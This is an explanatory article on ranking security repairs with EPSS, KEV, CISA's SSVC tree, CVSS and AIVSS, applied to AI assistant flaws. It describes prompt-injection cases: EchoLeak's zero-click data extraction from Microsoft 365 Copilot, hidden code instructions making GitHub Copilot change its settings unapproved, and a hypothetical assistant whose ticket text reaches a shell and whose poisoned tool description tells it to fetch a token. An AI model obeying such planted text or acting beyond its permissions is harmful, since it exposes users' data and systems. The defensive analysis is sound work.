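EPSS gives every published CVE a probability of exploitation within 30 days and a percentile that compares it with other CVEs. In an example from GitHub (2024), a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means that exploitation is very likely and that 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely targets. A flaw with a probability of only 7% can also be near the 95th percentile, because attackers ignore most published flaws. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a post by Empirical Security, which trains the model.

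While EPSS is a forecast, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a record of flaws that attackers have already used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept it since 2021. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which makes federal agencies set repair deadlines based on KEV status and three other facts. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* presents the rule as an SSVC tree. (CERT/CC is a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, where SSVC originated.) The tree has 16 paths:

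| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Technical impact | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
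| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

A system is publicly exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network. A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate every step up to and including exploitation. Total impact means full control of the software or disclosure of everything on the system. The tree does not use CVSS.

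CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) promises public answers for every CVE to every question except exposure, but VulnCheck's *CISA BOD 26-04* reports that 45.8% of CVEs have SSVC data. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it stands to gain from the gap. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the directive binds civilian agencies but not their contractors. Private companies can use the decision tree voluntarily.

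### Two public records

Two published flaws in Microsoft's AI assistants show what this data looks like for prompt injection. EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract internal data such as chat histories and documents without any action by the user. The other flaw affected GitHub Copilot in the Visual Studio code editor. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* explains that instructions hidden in source code could make Copilot edit a settings file without the user's approval, which led to code execution. Most of the values below come from GCVE's records of EchoLeak (2025) and the GitHub Copilot flaw (2025).

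| | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Copilot flaw (CVE-2025-53773) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness label | CWE-74, injection | CWE-77, command injection |
| Microsoft's CVSS score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.8 (High) |
| Separate score from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | 7.5 (High) | None |
| CISA's SSVC answers | Exploitation: none; automatable: yes; impact: total | Exploitation: none; automatable: no; impact: total |
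| EPSS probability | 7.17% (16 November 2026) | 12.09% (10 June 2026) |
| EPSS percentile | 94.4 | 94.0 |

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that EchoLeak isn't in KEV, and the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) has no KEV entry for the Copilot flaw.

Neither record is labeled CWE-1427 (prompt injection), so anyone searching for that type would miss both. EchoLeak's label was CWE-77 until February 2026, when it changed to the even broader CWE-74. The Copilot flaw is labeled command injection, which could lead a developer to assume that somebody forgot to check a value before running it, but the flaw also depended on an agent that could change its editor's settings without asking.

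The scores for EchoLeak differ because Microsoft counted damage beyond Copilot itself and a small loss of integrity, and the NVD counted neither. The damage beyond Copilot matters more, because counting it would by itself raise the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6. Assessors of any agent that reads other systems' data will also have to decide whether those systems are part of the agent.

Exploitation data also needs careful reading. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported no known exploitation and no action required from customers. Yet EchoLeak's EPSS score, which was 0.13% in early July 2025, had risen more than fiftyfold by November 2026. A dashboard sorted by EPSS would still place it in the top 6% of CVEs a year and a half after the fix.

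For the Copilot flaw, STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists Microsoft's verdict that exploitation is "less likely" and an EPSS score of 2.6%. By June 2026 the score had reached 12.09%. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Microsoft's verdict, because even a 12% chance means that exploitation probably won't happen within the month. CISA's answer of "none" for exploitation, recorded on 13 August 2025, is harder to defend. CERT/CC defines "none" as no active exploitation and no public demonstration, but the record already included a link that the NVD tags as an exploit.

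EchoLeak has the lower probability but the higher percentile, probably because the developers of EPSS recalibrated its probabilities in version 5, between the two dates. A team that repairs every finding with a probability above 10% should recheck that threshold whenever EPSS changes version.

### Exposure when the attack is text

EPSS and KEV are still useful for the assistant's libraries and the developers' editors, which do have CVEs. For its own findings, the company has to rely on logs, tests and published attacks against similar systems.

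It can still answer the other questions in CISA's tree, but the answer about exposure depends on what "exposed" means. Finding A is the path from ticket text to the shell. A script can file tickets, so A is automatable, and a shell gives total control. If "exposed" means that outsiders can connect to the assistant, the answer is no and the company has 60 days to fix A. But if outsiders can open tickets, their text reaches the model without any connection to the assistant. Counting that as exposure cuts the deadline to 3 days.

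A should get the shorter deadline because the attacker only needs to deliver text. For an agent, the company should list everyone whose words can reach the model, including people who write tickets, documents or tool descriptions. By the same reasoning, even a developer's laptop behind a firewall was exposed to the Copilot flaw as soon as the developer opened a stranger's code.

CERT/CC's definition of partial impact also covers attacks with an "importantly low" chance of total control. That doesn't fit A well, even though the test attack worked in only 3 of 20 trials, because an attacker can retry by filing as many tickets as the tracker allows.

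### Ranking by OWASP list position

Sorting the findings by OWASP number gives a different order for each list. The AIVSS document has its own list of ten core risks, which OWASP ranks from most to least severe based on expert judgment. That order differs from the agentic Top 10. The numbers in this table are based on the labels that point to each finding's repair, with alternatives in brackets.

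| Finding | Applications list | Agentic list | AIVSS core risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ticket text reaches the shell | 10 (or 1) | 5 (or 1) | 1 (or 10) |
| B, poisoned tool description | 4 (or 1) | 4 (or 1) | 1 (or 8) |
| C, open documentation index | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D, unneeded shell tool | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| E, repository token | Not listed | 3 | 2 |

D ranks first on the applications list and A ranks last of the four findings there, though both concern the same shell. E is missing from that list but ranks third or better on the other two. The assistant is the same in every column, so these differences come from the labels and the lists, and the company shouldn't use any of the three lists to order its repairs.

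### Ranking by AIVSS

An assessor in a hurry might borrow CVSS scores of 8.7 for A, 9.4 for B and 5.8 for C from OWASP's worked examples. With an agent rating of *F* = 6, a known method of attack (*T* = 0.97) and no mitigation (*M* = 1), the AIVSS scores are 9.5, 9.7 and 8.2.

The rating of 6 is reasonable for this assistant. It gets a full point each for tools, language, context and self-modification (it can write and run code) and half a point each for autonomy, non-determinism, opacity and persistence. The borrowed CVSS scores fit less well. A common route to 8.7 is full control of one system with no damage elsewhere, but A also exposes the repositories through the token. The example behind 5.8 involves an attacker with high privileges, while any employee can exploit C. These CVSS 4.0 vectors fit better:

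```text
A  AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:P/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N  9.2
B  AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N  9.3
C  AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:P/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N  6.9
```

In all three, the attack arrives over a network (`AV:N`) and a developer only has to use the assistant normally (`UI:P`). The attacker needs an ordinary account for A and C (`PR:L`), but none for B (`PR:N`) because the third party already controls the server. `SC:H` represents the loss of private code from the repositories. The vectors assume the token can read code but not change it. For C, the vector covers only the false answer a planted page would produce. While the assistant has a shell, a planted instruction could do as much harm as A.

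| Finding | Borrowed CVSS | AIVSS | Rescored CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.7 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| B | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| C | 5.8 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 |

A and B now tie. If the company's logs showed that the assistant had obeyed B's hidden instruction, *T* would rise to 1.00, but B's score would stay at 9.7. The score therefore gives no reason to fix B before A, even though someone has already planted the attack in B, while A is only a path an attacker could use.

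Findings D and E have no natural CVSS score because CVSS has no metric for an unneeded tool, a token's lifetime or the number of repositories a token should cover. Entering zero for CVSS would give both findings an AIVSS score of 5.8, all of it from the agent's rating. Leaving the field blank would probably put them at the bottom of the queue or remove them from it.

### Ranking by an SSVC tree for agents

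CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft decision tree that replaces the formula with three questions. The outcomes are defer, scheduled (repair in normal maintenance), out-of-cycle (repair sooner) and immediate.

One question concerns the agent as a whole. A "copilot" acts under human oversight and has no right to execute code. A "specialist" has significant autonomy in one domain and can use powerful tools. A "prime mover" can direct other systems or change its own logic. The coding assistant has a shell, so it can't be a copilot, and "specialist" fits best. That leaves this part of the tree:

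```text
Does anyone exploit the flaw?
├── No, and there is no public or well-known method
│   ├── contained impact ───── scheduled
│   ├── significant impact ─── scheduled
│   └── critical impact ────── out-of-cycle
├── No, but there is a public or well-known method
│   ├── contained impact ───── scheduled
│   ├── significant impact ─── out-of-cycle
│   └── critical impact ────── out-of-cycle
└── Yes
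    ├── contained impact ───── out-of-cycle
    ├── significant impact ─── immediate
    └── critical impact ────── immediate
```

Impact here means damage to the organisation. It is contained if it affects one user's data or a minor system, significant if it affects a major business function or an important internal system, and critical if it threatens the whole organisation or public safety. A, B, D and E are significant because the repositories are an important internal system. C is also significant because a false page can mislead every developer who uses the assistant.

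Attackers can exploit A and C with well-known methods. E requires no special method, since anyone who copies the token can log in with it. D has no exploit of its own. B's exploitation status is the hardest to classify because CERT/CC's definition of active exploitation requires credible public reporting, which an attack on one company's assistant may never get. The company should still count B as active, since the malicious text is already in place.

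| Finding | Exploitation | Outcome with the shell tool | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well-known method | Out-of-cycle | Closed |
| B | Active | Immediate | Out-of-cycle |
| C | Well-known method | Out-of-cycle | Scheduled |
| D | None | Scheduled | Closed |
| E | Well-known method | Out-of-cycle | Scheduled |

The tree separates B from A, which AIVSS did not. It can also handle D and E without a CVSS score. But it puts D last, even though removing the shell tool would close A and make every other finding less urgent. The last column assumes that the assistant, without the shell tool, would qualify as a copilot.

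The lower outcome for E shows a fault in applying the tree to credentials. The tree rates E as less urgent because the assistant is less powerful. But every developer can still read the token in the configuration file, whether or not the assistant has a shell, and a thief could use the token without the assistant.

OWASP's AIVSS score doesn't yet have a finished SSVC method. CERT/CC's introduction to the draft tree reads "AIVSS is... TODO WRITE ME", even though the decision table is labelled version 1.0.0. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends rating the agent once for the whole system and again after significant changes. This avoids repeated work, but the draft barely explains how to make the rating. A development page by ahouseholder, with changes from November 2025, derives the rating from 12 smaller judgements.

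A separate web tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, uses the name AIVSS-SSVC for a different method. It sorts findings by how far the company has assessed each risk, then by CVSS severity. A confirmed risk with a Low score therefore comes before a Critical flaw that nobody has assessed. The tool helps track which assessments are missing, and it sensibly avoids arithmetic on CVSS scores. But if a team used it as a repair queue, they could end up working on minor problems while a serious one waits for assessment. Findings D and E also need a CVSS score before they can enter the queue.

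### One repair for several findings

All three rankings treat each finding as a separate job with its own place in the queue. Repairs don't divide up so neatly.

| Repair | What it closes | What else it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shell tool | A and D | B, C and E lose the easiest route to running commands or reading the token |
| Replace the token with a short-lived, narrow one outside the file | E | A and B expose less code, for less time |
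| Disconnect the third party's server | B | Nothing else directly |
| Limit who can publish to the index | C | Fewer people can plant instructions |

Removing the shell tool closes A only if the developer also removes the shell call from the code. If the developer only deletes the tool from the list shown to the model, another part of the program may still pass the model's reply to the shell. The company should rescan the code to check.

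Removing the shell barely changes the AIVSS scores. If it lowers the tools and autonomy ratings by half a point each and the self-modification rating by a full point, *F* falls from 6 to 4. C's score then falls from 8.7 to 8.1, or from 8.2 to 7.4 with the borrowed CVSS score, and both results are still High. Even A would score 9.5 if someone recalculated its score instead of closing the finding.

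Deadlines set for each flaw separately have the same weakness. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* describes two flaws outside KEV, one in an internet-facing IBM web server and one in the login system of an internal Windows network. Each could wait under CISA's tree, but together they let an attacker move from the internet to control of the network. Securin sells a ranking product, but its objection also applies to the coding assistant, where an attacker can use A to get the token in E. Ranking A and E separately can leave both open too long.

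### Permissions first or flaws first

The shell and the token are shared permissions that make several findings worse. There is a good case for narrowing them before fixing the individual flaws. Narrower permissions limit the damage even from attacks that no scanner has found, and they keep working when the model or the attacker's wording changes. Fixing one ticket reader doesn't protect the assistant from outsiders' text that arrives through another tool.

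Permissions can take longer to change than a line of code, though. The build pipeline might depend on the same token, or developers might use the shell every day without anyone having recorded it. While the company investigates, an attacker can keep exploiting a flaw that somebody could have fixed in minutes. Narrower permissions also don't protect a developer who reads a false package address in the assistant's answer and types it in by hand. And the company may restore a permission a month after removing it because a new feature needs it.

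For this assistant, the case for fixing permissions first is stronger. It doesn't need the shell tool, so removing the tool would do little harm, and the company has to replace the token anyway. B is an exception because the attack is already in place and disconnecting the server takes almost no time. A company whose agent needed a shell would face a harder choice, and would probably do better to restrict the commands in A first and redesign the tool afterwards.

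### A repair order with interim measures

| When | Repair | If the repair has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| At once | B: disconnect the server and save the logs | Block the server's address on the company network |
| The same day | E: revoke the token and issue a short-lived one for the repositories the assistant needs | Accept the token only from the company's own network and watch for unfamiliar use |
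| The same day, or in the next release | D, and with it A: remove the shell tool and its code | Turn off auto-run, show the full command for approval, and run it in a container without the token or network access |
| Within the week | C: let only approved people publish to the index and review recent changes | Fix the package server's address in the assistant's settings and block all others |

E comes second because B's hidden instruction tells the model to fetch the repository token, so the company has to assume the token has already leaked unless its logs can rule that out. None of the rankings accounts for this connection. If the logs were complete and showed that the assistant had never obeyed the instruction, D could come before E, since removing the shell closes two findings. The order would also change if people outside the company could edit the index, because C would then be as urgent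 as A.

Requiring approval for shell commands is a weak interim measure, because a developer who approves dozens of harmless commands a day may approve a harmful one. The container is better because it still protects the token when the developer makes that mistake.

### Whether a ranking method improves repairs

The best evidence for any ranking method concerns EPSS, and it measures how well EPSS predicts exploitation. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) uses records of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited each month to compare EPSS with CVSS at equal coverage, meaning that both methods catch the same share of exploited flaws. Empirical Security reports that fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher would mean fixing more than half of all published flaws, most of which nobody will exploit. EPSS can reach similar coverage with much less work.

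Empirical Security also scored both recent versions on the same data from May 2026. On a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and perfect prediction gets 1, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. All of these figures come from the model's developers. The figures are good evidence that EPSS identifies likely targets better than severity does, but they don't show that teams using it suffer fewer breaches. A team with an excellent forecast can still fix vulnerabilities slowly or apply a patch that doesn't work.

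No published study appears to have compared repair outcomes between teams that used different ranking methods, and for agents there isn't even evidence on prediction. That evidence would be hard to gather while so many flaws in agents never enter a public record. The company can at least keep its own evidence by recording how long each flaw stayed open, whether the original attack still worked after the repair and whether the problem came back in a later scan.
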